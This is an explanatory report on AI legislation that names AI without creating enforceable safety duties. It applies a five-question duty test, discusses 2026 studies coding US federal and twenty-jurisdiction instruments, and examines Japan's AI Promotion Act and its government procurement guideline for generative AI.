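# AI laws that name the technology without regulating its safety

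## What it means for a law to name AI without regulating its safety

Governments around the world have passed what people call artificial intelligence (AI) laws, but these laws do very different things. Some require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to tell an authority when a system has injured someone. Others fund computing centres, create a council of advisers, require labels on synthetic images or set the terms on which a data centre may connect to the power grid. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems, and the media described them all as "AI legislation".

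The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines general-purpose AI and requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially, by attacking their own models in search of dangerous failures, or face fines. The European Commission's 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act also defines general-purpose AI. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the AI rules of nineteen countries and territories and the EU provision by provision, finds nothing in the proposal that governs the class it defines, and so nothing that requires developers to work on the safety of these models.

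### Safety properties and what laws regulate instead

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of safety from an international standard, under which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, bring about "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". A driving system may be safe on a dry motorway and unsafe in snow, so calling it safe means little without specifying the conditions. NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, a list that does not include the definition of safety.

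US Department of Homeland Security guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, which appear in Industrial Cyber's *MITIGATING AI RISK*, describe safety in NIST's sense as "a property of a system". On this definition, safety belongs to the system itself, not to the paperwork or the building around it. A safety property is therefore a feature of a model or system that affects whether it causes serious harm. Dangerous capabilities are the clearest example, since a tester can measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do towards, say, a biological weapon. Another safety property is whether people can stop the system. NIST recommends being able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that strays from its intended function, and a few governments have begun to write tests for this. Reliability, which NIST defines as the ability to perform as required without failure,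 is also relevant. NIST lists it separately from safety, but the two are hard to separate where a failure could injure people.

Much AI legislation deals with matters other than safety, such as energy use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers of general-purpose models in the EU must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption, among other technical details. The figure may be useful to people who plan power supply, but two models that use the same amount of energy can differ completely in what they will help a user do. A data centre would put the same strain on the grid or the river whatever model it housed, even if a power-hungry one counts as unsafe under NIST's definition of safety, which includes the environment. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists energy and environmental effects among the risks that AI shares with other software.

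Data sovereignty laws determine which country's rules govern data and often where a company must store it, but a model trained only on data stored domestically is just as able to write malicious code. California's AI Transparency Act, one of Curl and Rozenshtein's examples, requires developers of generative models to enable digital watermarks and records of where content came from. These labels help viewers judge whether a photograph is real, but they don't prevent a model from giving accurate instructions for making a poison.

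The cybersecurity of a data centre is harder to classify. NIST considers a system secure when it maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Locks, guards and network monitoring serve that end without making the model any less dangerous when authorised users run it. But NIST also names the theft of models as a common security concern, and a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the developer's safeguards. An obligation to protect a dangerous model's weights therefore concerns safety, unlike an obligation to protect customer records held in the same building.

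### The legal terms

Binding law, or hard law, consists of statutes and regulations that create legally enforceable duties. Soft law consists of guidance, codes and guidelines that create no enforceable duty of their own. A provision's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Schwab and colleagues recorded the force of each provision's language separately from the legal status of the document containing it, and found that most provisions with "must" in them sat outside binding law. A bill, for example, binds nobody until a legislature passes it, however strict its language. Ignoring soft law can still have consequences. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates gives its licensed banks guidance on AI, and a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

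Many of the terms for the parties involved come from the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, but private, non-professional use does not count. If a hospital buys a triage tool from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the tool's provider. The company whose language model runs inside the tool is the model's provider.

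An AI model is the trained core, with parameters that stay fixed after training, and an AI system adds the components people need to operate it. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks competently, and other firms can build it into many products. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

Some legislators target the largest models with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The European Commission says this figure is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most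 advanced so far. A model needs far less computation to count as general-purpose, and the Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations as a marker. In addition to meeting the ordinary obligations, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

Computation is a stand-in for danger that a developer can count and a regulator can write into a statute as a single number. But it measures the work that went into training, not how dangerous the resulting model is, which is one reason the AI Act treats its threshold as a presumption that a provider may try to rebut.

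A rule on a model applies because of what the model is or can do, wherever it ends up, while a rule on use applies because of what somebody does with a system, such as faking a candidate's voice before an election. Schwab and colleagues point out that a tester can check a capability before release, but an authority can enforce a rule on use only once someone has broken it or harm has occurred. In their example, the developer's choices of training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children, and after that the images may appear anywhere the model reaches.

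Rules on use can target the one application that does the damage. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions become blunter further up the supply chain, and that restricting offensive capabilities may degrade useful ones. A country can sensibly regulate both the development and the use of AI, but if it regulates only use, the company that trained the model may have no legal obligations to it.

### The duty test

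A safety duty is a legal obligation to assess, test, limit, secure or report on a safety property. Whether a clause creates a working one depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must they do, and to what standard?
4. By when?
5. What follows if they do not do it?

These questions form the duty test, which extends a four-part test that Schwab and colleagues designed for the reporting of serious incidents. Their test requires an addressee (the body that receives the report), a trigger (the harm that sets off the duty), a period and a consequence, and they argue that a reporting duty is unenforceable in practice if any of the four is missing. The duty test keeps the trigger, period and consequence unchanged. The addressee becomes part of the third question, because sending a report to a named body is only one of many things a law might require.

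Who must act, and to what standard, are additional questions. The required act is fairly clear when a law calls for a report, but not when it calls for a safety test. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions on safety testing name the kind of test but omit the threshold, the benchmark and the result that would count as a failure.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has a reporting rule that answers all five questions, and Schwab and colleagues cite it as an example of a mature regime. When personal data is breached, the organisation that controls it must notify a named supervisory authority within seventy-two hours or face a fine. But the rule is not a safety duty, because it concerns personal data. If a model helped someone contaminate a reservoir without leaking any personal records, the rule would not require a report. A clause's answers to the five questions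 therefore matter here only if the clause concerns a safety property.

How strictly to mark the answers is a matter of judgement. A duty to report "without undue delay" is weaker than one with a fixed deadline, but it can still be enforced, because a regulator or a court can decide that six months was undue delay. Schwab and colleagues seem too severe in treating such a duty as having no period, on the ground that there is no point at which anyone breaches it. Open standards should be treated with the same leniency. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as Curl and Rozenshtein describe it, required companies that build high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" that their products do not discriminate against consumers. The phrase is vague on its own, but the act tied it to risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which an inspector can ask to see.

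### One clause, five questions

An invented but typical clause, "providers shall ensure that AI systems are safe and trustworthy", is about safety and uses the word "shall", which expresses obligation.

The clause does name providers as the ones who must act, but this only partly settles who is responsible. Because the clause refers to systems, the company that trained the underlying model could argue that the duty belongs to the firm that built a product on it. Real instruments have the same flaw. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues often could not tell whether a rule covered training a model, deploying a system or both.

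Such a law sets no trigger for the duty it imposes, so the duty might begin when training ends, when the product goes on sale, at each update or at the first complaint. It might apply to a spam filter as well as a frontier model. A provider with a hundred small tools and one very capable model cannot tell from the text where to start.

The clause tells the provider to "ensure" a result but doesn't require any specific act, such as running a test, keeping a record or limiting release. The adjectives "safe" and "trustworthy" don't set a standard either. "Safe", in NIST's sense, depends on defined conditions, and the clause defines none. "Trustworthy" is even less definite. NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum", divides it into seven characteristics that often conflict, and leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement. That is reasonable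 in a voluntary guide for organisations that know their own products. In a statute, it lets the provider choose the metric, so a provider that measures only accuracy and finds it high can declare that it has complied.

The clause also has no deadline and no penalty, but the same law may set a commencement date or contain a chapter of penalties for every breach, and a ministry may have defined "safe" for a given product in regulations. Anyone applying the test therefore has to read the whole statute and the rules under it before concluding that an answer is missing. If the missing pieces aren't there either, the clause provides one partial answer out of five, and no provider has to do anything differently when it comes into force. A judge might still cite it in a negligence case, and a regulator might rely on it when writing guidance.

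### The forms the gap takes

Laws that name AI without regulating its safety tend to fall short in one of six ways, and a single law can combine several.

- A law may be for promotion only, directing the state to encourage AI research, investment and adoption while placing no safety duty on any company.
- It may contain a real duty behind a threshold few models meet, so that hardly any provider, or none, has to comply.
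- It may announce a duty but leave the content to later rules, such as a decree or technical regulation that the government has yet to issue.
- The duties may remain in bills, complete on paper and without legal force until a legislature passes them.
- A government may write rules for AI infrastructure only, that is, for the data centres, chips, cloud services and power supply used to train and run AI, and leave the models themselves alone.
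- It may set up an evaluation body, a public institute that tests AI models, without giving it power to act on the results by delaying a release, ordering a repair or imposing a fine.

Some of these gaps are easier to fix than others. A government can usually issue a missing decree without going back to parliament, and a high threshold may catch more models as training runs grow, but a promotion law can't place a duty on anyone without new legislation. Where an evaluation body lacks powers, the expertise is already in place. Schwab and colleagues found that only one of the evaluation bodies they examined can act on its findings: the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They attribute the weakness of the rest to their mandates rather than a lack of technical skill. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*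 (2026), which assessed 24 countries, is less encouraging about technical skill. It rates most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety, evaluation, verification and accountability.

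## How often laws mention AI risks without setting duties

The usual way to measure AI legislation is to count laws. The latest figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The Group of Twenty (G20) large economies had no AI-related laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. Over the whole period, the United States passed the most national laws (25), followed by South Korea (17), Japan and France (10 each) and Italy (9). US state legislatures passed 150 in 2025 alone, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. US federal bodies issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016.

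These counts can't show how many of the laws contain safety duties. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the G20 series, explains that the count relies on automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", along with AI-based analysis and manual checks. Each enacted law counts once, whatever it requires. A US state law qualifies if its final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". California's SB 53, which requires large model developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, therefore adds one to the total, and so does Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict the use of computing resources.

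The count of AI regulations can rise even when a government removes safety rules. The federal regulations that Stanford HAI highlights for 2025 include an executive order that required agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under an earlier order on safe AI development if those actions conflicted with the new policy.

The G20 series also includes only one law from China, although the World Internet Conference lists rules from China's Cyberspace Administration on generative AI services, labels for synthetic content and human-like chatbots. The series excludes nine of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Stanford HAI itself warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. To find out how often laws go beyond a mention, researchers have to examine their contents, and two research groups published large studies of this kind in 2026.

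### AI risks in 684 US federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 US federal documents treat 24 risks from AI. The documents, which include statutes, bills, regulations, executive orders and agency papers, all had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They come from AGORA, an archive of AI-specific laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains.

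Each document received a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A score of 1 means that the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2, "minimal coverage", means that it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and includes no specific measure against it. A score of 3, "good coverage", requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which usually take up at least a paragraph. The document has to address the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board doesn't cover the risk of governance failure unless it describes how such a board might fail.

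Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention it. Depth is the share of those mentioning documents that give it good coverage. The security of AI systems has the greatest breadth, since 332 documents mention it, or 48.5 percent. But only 73 of the 332 give it good coverage, so its depth is 22 percent. The other 259 raise the subject without describing a specific measure. These are the figures for security and six other risks, most of which concern safety properties:

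| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
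| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

No risk received good coverage in even half of the documents that mention it. Toxic content came closest, and more than half of the risks had a depth below a third. The percentages at the bottom of the table mean little as rates because they are based on so few documents. The depth of 11.1 percent for multi-agent risks, for example, represents one document of nine. These risks arise when AI systems interact, such as by colluding or setting off a chain of failures. When so few documents mention a risk, its low breadth matters more than its depth. Ten documents from six years of federal bills, rules and orders described detailed measures against AI systems that pursue their own goals.

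Federal documents are more specific about the government's own work with AI than about the industry that builds it. Of the 14 sectors the study scored, public administration and national security were covered in by far the greatest depth, with good coverage in 269 of 392 documents and 282 of 415 respectively. The information sector, which Hung and colleagues associate with frontier AI development, had good coverage in 139 of 310.

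### A language model as coder

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned these scores for the whole archive after a pilot. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a narrow basis for the 16,416 risk scores in the US study (684 documents times 24 risks), and Hung and colleagues call for more extensive validation.

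The model may also tend to find risks in texts that do not really address them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents results from the same coding project, warns of this bias, called over-attribution, among others. An earlier version of the map said that the model had misinterpreted the governance failure category so badly that its results there were unusable. The US study's figure for that category, 107 of 267, is one of its higher depths and deserves less trust than the rest.

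Over-attribution could make coverage look thinner than it is, because false brief mentions inflate the number of documents counted as mentioning a risk and so lower its depth. For toxic content to reach a depth of 50 percent, only four of its 21 brief mentions would have to be wrong, so the finding that no risk reaches half could easily be wrong for risks at the top of the list. For the security of AI systems to reach the same depth, 186 of its 259 brief mentions would have to be wrong, assuming its 73 top scores are right. Such a high error rate is hard to believe even with a poor coder, so the wide gap between mention and detail for security probably isn't an artefact of the method.

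A document can also score high without imposing a safety duty, because the rubric doesn't cover who must act, by when, or what happens if they don't. A long passage on how an agency will study model failures could earn a 3 without obliging any company to do anything. A single sentence ordering developers to report a dangerous malfunction to a named agency within three days or pay a fine would pass the duty test, but it would be shorter than the paragraph that good coverage typically takes. Depth is best read as a rough guide to how often a document contains enough detail for a duty to be possible.

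### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

The study by Schwab and colleagues comes closer to applying the duty test, because it records the legal force of each provision and the party it binds. It covers twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, so it leaves out the United States and China. In June and July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

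The researchers found 101 instruments with 382 provisions that require, recommend or forbid something in these areas. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The researchers recorded 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI and say that about half are binding, which would be roughly half of all the binding provisions. Only about a fifth of the 24 prohibitions on capabilities are binding.

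Evaluation has the largest gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on it, but only six of the provisions are binding. Two of the six require an evaluation but place no duty on the company that built the model, since one has the European Commission carry out the checks and the other concerns AI in Brazilian courts. Another two do not require anyone to carry out an evaluation. The remaining two, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act, require a developer to evaluate its model. The other 130 provisions are in guidance, strategies and bills. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment by the organisation that built or uses a system, and some of these offer an independent assessor as an alternative.

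Rules on incident reporting are rarer and less complete. Of 27 provisions, three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU rules backed by fines. The third is a Brazilian judicial resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI and provides for corrective measures if they don't. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence.

The three complete provisions do not include the AI Act's duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is also backed by fines. If open deadlines like this one count, as they do under the duty test, at least four of the 27 provisions are complete. This duty is particularly important because it binds the developers of the most capable models. The great majority of the provisions still lack a deadline, a consequence or both.

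### Why the researchers recorded absences

Besides the 382 provisions, the dataset contains 205 records of rules that the researchers looked for and did not find. Most trackers of AI policy list only the rules that exist. If a country has no entry under incident reporting, a reader can't tell whether somebody searched its laws and found nothing or whether nobody looked. Because this dataset also records absences, readers can compare the rules found with those missing and calculate how common a gap is.

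Schwab and colleagues recorded that an area had no relevant instruments only after a researcher had searched every type of official source with the same set of terms. An outside expert then received a report on the jurisdiction and could point out instruments the researcher had missed. Where the team could not complete the search, it marked the area as uncertain. The findings still depend on the quality of the search, and the researchers accept that a team with more resources, or with native speakers of the language, might overturn some of them.

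The contrast is most striking for reporting, with 78 recorded absences against the 27 provisions. The 78 are dataset records, not countries. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law directly imposes one in France and Germany.

The study has other limitations. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their spread of regions, wealth and influence rather than at random, so 22 percent is not an estimate for the world. They created one record for each section of an instrument, so a statute with many short sections counts for more than one with a few long ones. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, and acknowledge that this helps to explain why the EU covers them so fully. Language models proposed the coding for 471 of the 587 records, but unlike in the US study, a researcher checked every field against the original text. For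 instruments in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, the team relied on machine translation with further checks.

### Two other assessments

Two assessments with different methods give similar results, though neither is strong evidence. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and enforcement mechanisms were almost entirely missing. Only one person did the scoring, and the average makes narrow laws look weaker than they are. A law that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the other 28 would average about 0.1, even if it did exactly what its drafters intended. The finding on enforcement is more informative than the average.

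The World Internet Conference looked at countries' arrangements as a whole, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Schwab and colleagues excluded duties that only a near miss would trigger, so the two studies measure slightly different things. Both still found that reporting is one of the weakest parts of AI governance.

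### From thin text to thin protection

The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that people have little protection from the risks that AI laws mention briefly, because there are several steps between what a document contains and what happens to people.

The US documents include both enacted law and proposals, so Hung and colleagues describe what they measure as "documentary attention". A detailed bill raises the depth figure for every risk it covers in detail, even if Congress never passed it. Enacted law covers the risks in less depth than the figures suggest if the detailed texts are mostly bills, and in more depth if the brief mentions are mostly in bills. The published totals don't separate enacted law from proposals, so they can't show which is the case.

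The archive also gives equal weight to documents of very different importance. One entry is a section on National Weather Service research fellowships in a flood-monitoring law, and it names AI as a possible research topic. A model-testing requirement would not belong there. Entries like this lower the breadth figures but are not evidence of a failure to regulate. They affect the depth figures only if they mention one of the 24 risks.

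A larger problem is that neither study can show whether product safety law, negligence law or a sector's existing regulator already deals with a risk. AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it. Schwab and colleagues included technology-neutral rules only if the text explicitly covered AI-generated material or conduct and targeted a harm specific to general-purpose AI.

Finance shows how counting mentions in AI documents can mislead. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, whose median rating of the finance and insurance sector was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. For every broad group of risks, fewer than 30 percent of the relevant documents mention the sector, and it has the largest gap between vulnerability and coverage of the 14 sectors. But financial firms are also among the most heavily regulated businesses. A bank's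 obligations to prevent fraud still apply when the fraudster uses a language model. The researchers point this out, but add that general rules may not cover newer problems such as decisions that nobody can explain.

General law covers some AI risks better than others. Fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy were illegal in many places before AI, and agencies exist to investigate them. No comparable body of law deals with a model that resists being shut down, or with groups of AI agents whose interactions cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Hung and colleagues found that risks with an established regulatory category tend to receive more attention and detail, while newer risks without one remain vague. The gaps in AI-specific text may therefore fall partly where older law is weakest. The United Kingdom's approach depends on a separate question, whether existing regulators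 are enough.

A provision's legal status can also be a misleading guide to its effect. The Japanese expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. A method that sorts provisions by legal status would classify both as non-binding and miss their effects. Schwab and colleagues learned of these effects only from interviews, which they held for three of the twenty jurisdictions.

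The opposite error is to mistake strong or lengthy text for effective protection. Of 39 absolute prohibitions in their dataset, 27 name no way of detecting a breach, so violations may go unnoticed. Hung and colleagues likewise say that their depth measure captures how detailed a governance measure is, not whether it is technically feasible or works in practice. A very specific rule can even do harm by locking in the wrong safeguard.

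Hung and colleagues cautiously use the phrase "symbolic governance" for documents that acknowledge risks without turning them into operational or enforceable terms. They say that the brevity they found could indicate symbolic governance, but that length and specificity alone cannot establish it. They suggest that legislators may instead want flexible rules, be avoiding overlap with existing law, or lack the technical expertise to write more. Calling a law symbolic is a claim about its effects, so testing it would require evidence from outside the text, such as whether companies change their practices, whether authorities receive the reports they are due, and whether those reports lead to any action.

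Inferring weak protection from sparse legal text is safest when a risk calls for a specific act that other laws are unlikely to require. One such act is testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities before release. A negligence suit comes after the harm, and a bank supervisor has no authority over a model developer that isn't a bank. In jurisdictions without a binding evaluation rule, only a surprisingly specific provision in a general statute would make developers run such tests.

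## Japan: a promotion law without penalties

Japan's national AI statute, usually called the AI Promotion Act, directs the state to encourage AI and requires very little of companies. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Schwab and colleagues list Japan among the jurisdictions with no binding provisions on general-purpose AI in the four areas they studied. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add safety duties and penalties, but had not yet submitted it to the Diet.

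### What the act contains

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) is the government's English version of the statute. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to improve citizens' lives and the economy by promoting AI research, development and use. Article 2 defines AI-related technology as the technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, together with the information-processing systems that use it. This definition covers both chess programs and frontier models. No article singles out general-purpose models, sets a compute threshold or lets a minister designate a model as high-risk.

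Article 3(4) comes closest to regulating safety. It states that AI developed or used for wrong purposes, or by inappropriate methods, could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It therefore requires transparency and "other necessary measures", but doesn't specify who must take them.

Most of the other articles assign duties to the state. The national government must support research, widen access to large computing facilities and datasets, train specialists and educate the public. Article 13 requires it to write guidelines on appropriate AI development and use, in line with international norms. The Prime Minister chairs an AI strategy headquarters, made up of all cabinet ministers, which drafts a basic plan for the cabinet to approve. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, the government adopted the guidelines on 19 December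 2025 and the first basic plan four days later.

The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) calls the act a framework law, meaning one that sets national policy without specific regulations or penalties. Japan has other framework laws, and they can greatly affect ministries and budgets even when companies barely notice them.

### The duty test applied to Articles 7 and 16

Only Article 7 deals with the responsibilities of businesses. They must try to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Article 16 tasks the national government with investigating AI trends and harmful cases and advising businesses based on its findings.

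| Question | Article 7 | Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | The national government |
| What triggers the duty? | A government measure to promote AI | For the analysis of cases, an infringement of citizens' rights or interests |
| What must they do, and to what standard? | Cooperate, to no stated standard | Collect information, analyse cases and give guidance or advice, to no stated standard |
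| By when? | No time limit | No time limit |
| What follows if they do not? | No penalty | No penalty for the government, or for a business that ignores its advice |

*Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes Article 7 as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a common type of reasonable-efforts obligation in Japanese law. The official translation uses "must" for businesses and "endeavor" for citizens and research institutes, so the drafters may have wanted more from companies. The difference is slight in practice, since the act has no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) also describes the article's responsibilities as non-binding.

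What cooperation involves depends on the measure. Cooperating with a prefecture's scheme to get small firms using AI has nothing to do with safety. Under the December 2025 guidelines, cooperation could in principle include testing a model, but a company might disagree about how much testing cooperation requires, and the act makes no public body responsible for deciding.

Article 16, which news reports often describe as a power to investigate AI companies, is weak because it doesn't let officials enter premises, demand documents or compel answers. Article 25 allows the strategy headquarters to ask private parties for help when it finds this "particularly necessary", again with no sanction for refusing. Chambers adds that the government may publish the name of a business that violates its obligations, an idea FPF traces to Japanese news reports. Article 16 doesn't mention naming businesses,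 but it allows the government to provide information and take "other necessary measures". Officials could probably name a company on that basis, but the act doesn't set out when they should.

The act is thus a law for promotion only, and its drafters meant it to be.

### The case for leaving duties out

The Japanese government was worried about having too little AI. FPF cites figures that rank the country twelfth in the world for private AI investment, far behind the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and a 2024 white paper set the aim of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". Penalties could have discouraged the investment the government wanted. Officials also supported an approach to regulation they call agile governance. They argue that detailed rules soon become obsolete in a field that changes this quickly, whereas a ministry can revise guidance as soon as it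 learns something new.

Guidance has moved faster than statute. About six months after the cabinet approved the basic plan, the government published a draft revision. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft drew attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Officials outlined a statutory amendment on the same danger five months later. But the basic plan is a programme for the government, so revising it quickly changes nothing for a developer that does not cooperate.

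Supporters of the act also point out that existing laws, including a national data-protection law, still apply. A Cabinet Office working group that began reviewing the act in October 2026 considered which AI risks these laws could handle. The Japanese news report *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) is based on the group's papers. Officials divided AI into systems above and below some level of performance, and risks into specified ones and all others. They thought existing laws and guidelines could handle every combination except the specified risks of high-performance AI, for which they saw a strong need for binding law.

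One member of the group explained that Japan's sector laws regulate businesses close to the point where somebody uses a product, so no rules apply while a company develops and experiments with a model. Existing law is therefore a poor reason for leaving a duty to test frontier models out of the promotion law.

### Rules for the AI that government buys

Japan does have detailed requirements for the AI systems that its government buys and uses. The Digital Agency, which oversees government IT, published the current rules in June 2026 as *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), announced in English as *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). The rules revise a first edition from May 2025, and most of them took effect on 1 September 2026.

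At the start of a project, each ministry's chief AI officer works with the officials planning the system to rate its risk. They consider who will use the system, whether an official checks its output before anyone relies on it, and whether an error could seriously affect people's rights, safety or property. In one of the guideline's examples, a tool that answers emails without human review counts as high-risk even if only one ministry uses it. The ministry must report projects that are probably high-risk to an advisory board of experts and officials, but the chief AI officer makes the final decision.

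The planners then use two check sheets. The first lists requirements for the supplier, which they write into the tender specification. These cover areas such as the supplier's AI governance, data handling, security, prevention of false output and incident response. The second lists contract terms, such as those on maintaining quality, which planners only have to consider including. They can also drop requirements that don't suit the project. For example, a tool for searching internal documents may not need controls on harmful output.

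Before release, the planners run test scenarios to confirm that the system is stable and good enough for its purpose, and the guideline suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. When the underlying model receives a major update or substantial further training, earlier checks may reveal little about the new version. Before offering it to users, the officials running the system must check its output for quality, inappropriate content and bias, and review security and cost again. The Digital Agency added this step in the 2026 revision.

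This re-verification rule does better on the duty test than anything in the act. The responsible officials, the trigger and the deadline are clear. The standard is looser, because each ministry decides what quality it expects and may take cost into account. The guideline has no penalty for skipping the check and doesn't list dangerous capabilities as something to check, although a tester looking for inappropriate content might come across some.

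The guideline is addressed to government staff, who have to hold suppliers to it through tenders, contracts and supervision, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. It applies widely within government. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* reports a Digital Agency survey in which about 90 percent of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, with no reported risk incidents. But the guideline excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information on national security and public order, and it is optional for local governments. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, are subject to its oversight and incident-reporting arrangements but not its detailed requirements.

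A ministry often buys from a cloud provider that offers other companies' models on its platform, so it may not deal directly with the company that trained the model. Under the government's security assessment scheme for cloud services, the provider can register the platform without listing each model on it. If a ministry uses a public chatbot on standard terms, its officials compare those terms with the check sheets. If the terms fall short, they have to seek an individual contract or not use the chatbot. A large ministry might get the contract it wants, but the concessions don't automatically extend to a hospital or school that uses the same model.

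### Whether companies obey guidance

The argument for the act depends heavily on how companies respond to guidance, because revising guidance quickly is no use if nobody follows it. The expert who told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey" cited the national-security screening of telecommunications suppliers as the model case. The government issued guidance without naming its target, and the companies knew whom it meant. Schwab and colleagues call the effect of such instruments "administrative and commercial compulsion, rather than legal force".

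This is plausible for telecommunications. An operator depends on the ministry for licences and spectrum and will need its goodwill again, so defying it over one supplier would not be worth the risk. FPF adds that Japanese businesses care greatly about their reputations, which makes the threat of public naming more serious than it sounds.

Still, the evidence is one anonymous interview. A member of the Cabinet Office working group was less positive about the AI Promotion Act itself, saying that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 works in some places and not in others, and that it may be time to make some disclosure compulsory, according to 日本時事新聞. Both accounts could be right, since a company may follow an instruction from the ministry that licenses it but decline to give its safety test results to a government office that has no leverage over it.

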